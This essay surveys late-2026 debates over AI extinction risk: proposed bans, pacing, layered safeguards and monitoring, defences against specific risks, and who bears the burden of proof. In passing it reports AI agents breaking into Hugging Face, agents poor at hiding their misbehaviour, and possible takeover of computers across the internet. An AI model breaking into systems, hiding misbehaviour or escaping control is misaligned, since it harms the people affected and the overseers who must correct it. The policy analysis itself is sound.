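In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti argues that slowing down alone would do nothing about the threat of extinction. His organisation, ControlAI, has drafted a bill that would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone, and the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill of this kind in September 2026. Such a ban would be difficult to apply because somebody would have to recognise which projects might produce superintelligence before they did so, and MIRI itself warns that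 the point of no return is hard to predict. A ban with a wide safety margin would also prohibit a good deal of useful AI.

Some supporters of a global pause don't want careful developers to stop alone. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander worries that if the most careful companies and researchers leave and the global pause never happens, everyone will be worse off. His view depends on the further assumption that careful developers make a race safer.

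### Slowing down to gain time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

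Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too limited to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would give companies time to align and protect their models, and outsiders time to check the results, without halting training altogether.

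*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legal limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

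That belief is the added premise that separates Amodei from MIRI, and he gives little support for it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it can't. He also asks whether Amodei would welcome an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition comes from fear of competitors and how much from confidence in safeguards.

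In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so they need a weaker premise than a call for a slowdown would. Someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary can still support the request, as long as there is a real chance that it will be and the tools would take time to build. The risk is that governments never build the tools or never use them.

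### Improving the layers while proceeding

The largest developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have mostly continued developing AI while adding safeguards. In DeepMind's 2025 safety approach, training should make the model behave well, while monitoring and access controls limit the damage if training fails. Continuing development in this way also assumes that people will notice serious problems while they can still fix them, and that developers will act on them.

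Barak's reasons for expecting gradual failures defend the first half of that premise well, but even he doesn't think the present course is good enough. According to thezvi's summary in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak proposes that people use monitoring and trusted AI systems to stay ahead of misaligned systems and keep those below the level at which they could endanger the world. Barak expects this to fail at the current rate of progress. It would require a cap on that rate, and he doesn't know a good way to set or impose one. thezvi concludes that "The Plan is No Plan", because developers are simply improving existing techniques and hoping for the best.

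This is a little harsh, since most engineering becomes safe through improvements to existing techniques. But the approach sets no point at which a developer should stop, so a developer can respond to any failure, however bad, by adding a layer and continuing. In practice this position has moved closer to Amodei's since September, when OpenAI's chief executive agreed that the industry should pace its progress. Business Standard reports that some researchers at the leading companies go further and question whether companies should keep training more capable models before safety methods improve.

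### Dealing with specific risks

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that companies need better ways to control their agents, but they reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They think governments should identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build a defence against each. They also think companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that standards for how companies organise themselves should slow down the careless ones. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that introduced their position, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues against treating it as a separate species.

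They rely on what they call the continuity hypothesis. They think the incidents of 2026 support it, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. If this pattern continues, society will get further warnings and respond to them.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI could become dangerous in ways that even its developers don't foresee, and that governments may have to keep some products off the market. They argue that such restrictions would be more burdensome and less effective than investing in resilience. They suggest that governments find restrictions tempting because justifying action against a few AI companies is easier than improving defences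 across a whole society. But they admit that attackers can use a new ability immediately, without the slow reorganisation that delays its effects on the economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan's programme is useful whatever one thinks of superintelligence, and much of it could start now. Its weak point, like Thompson's, is that nobody can build a specific defence against a danger they haven't identified. General measures such as offline backups help with some surprises, but probably not with an adversary looking for whatever is still undefended. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cyberattacks, which suggests how hard it is to keep the list of dangers up to date.

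Liability would not fill this gap, since no company could pay for a catastrophe. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, but he also wants regulation.

### People who think the danger overstated

Some critics reject the argument much earlier. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call Yudkowsky and Soares's book the closest thing to "a canonical case for AI doom", and begin their critique by saying that readers would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence. They have a commercial interest in AI, but the demand for evidence is fair. Premises 1 and 4 are forecasts about systems that don't exist, so they are supported mostly by analogy and by evidence from much weaker models, as are forecasts that everything will be fine.

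Amodei has made a similar complaint about some people who warned about AI before him. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that they "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Opponents now say much the same about Amodei, who writes that people have accused him of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture regulators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public.

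Others object to what governments might do in the name of safety. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump turned down the September proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Trump feared that a slowdown would end the United States' lead, while Global Times feared that it would protect that lead.

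Amodei says that China must not overtake the United States, and he supports limits on chip exports, so the Chinese suspicion has some basis. This doesn't show that safeguards are stronger than they look. An interested party can be right about a danger and still propose a rule that mainly benefits itself, so there is good reason to judge the rule separately from the warning.

### Two mistaken inferences

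The fact that each layer can fail doesn't show that the whole defence will fail, because the layers may rarely fail in the same case. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. A list of accidents shows how systems fail, but working out how often they fail also requires counting the successes.

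The inference becomes more reasonable over long periods. A defence with a 0.1% chance of failing completely in any year has about a 10% chance of failing in a century, and a 63% chance in a thousand years, unless somebody improves it. Yudkowsky and Soares could also make a better argument than the mistaken one, because they expect superintelligence to create a condition in which all the layers fail. Critics have to answer that claim about a shared cause, not just point out that imperfect layers can protect one another.

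The opposite mistake is to infer from the lack of a catastrophe so far that the layers are good enough. About four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared. If the yearly chance of catastrophe had been constant, four years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 53% a year. Nobody sensible thinks the risk was that high, but that is because early models could do little damage and people know something about how they work. The clean record adds very little to those reasons, and it comes from models that couldn't have taken over even without safeguards.

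A clean record is also weak evidence if nobody looks closely. When August audits organisations, she asks for their records of systems that behaved in unintended ways without causing harm, and most have none. By late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of which may have been trivial.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but whoever reaches the top rung sets off an explosion that kills everyone, and nobody can see where the top is. On such a ladder, a safe climb so far is no evidence about the next rung. Barak doesn't think experience with AI so far resembles this. He may be right, but the climb so far would have been safe in either case. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as whether small failures give warning of larger ones.

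### Who should have to prove what

Each side asks the other for proof. In the discussion of Barak's post, one commenter argues that anyone who wants humanity to gamble on superintelligence must show that present methods are very likely to keep working when conditions change. Another replies that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that changed conditions don't by themselves make failure likely. If neither side can prove its case, the conclusion depends on which side has the burden of proof.

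The earlier inequality suggests who should bear the burden of proof. If stopping would remove the risk, going ahead is justified only when *p* is less than *B*/*D*. If a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, a developer would need to show that the risk is below 0.1%, while a critic would only need to show that nobody can rule out a risk that high. Lawfare's objection that the extinction thesis is unproven is a reason to doubt that doom is certain, but a poor reason to go ahead.

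Irreversibility strengthens the case for putting the burden on developers, because people can still choose to build a system after a delay but can't reverse an extinction. Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, and most of the people they put at risk have not agreed to that risk. thezvi argues that people building something that might kill everyone need "a damn good reason" to continue.

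Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower medical progress would mean more deaths like his. No one can prove that a new technology carries no risk, so if supporters of a ban treat *D* as infinite, they will find even the smallest risk unacceptable and no evidence could end the ban. They need to state what evidence would be enough. MIRI's proposed standard is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves, which is demanding but possible to meet.

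A reasonable division of the burden of proof would require developers to justify each step that might lead to irreversible harm, with stronger evidence as their systems become more capable. People who want a company or country to stop alone should have to show that this would lower total risk, and people who want worldwide controls should have to show that governments could enforce them and later lift them. Inexpensive preparations that commit nobody to stopping, such as the tools the employees asked for, need much less proof.

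Another question is who decides whether a developer has met its burden. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks that would include independent oversight of advanced models. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but for now that decision is left to Anthropic.
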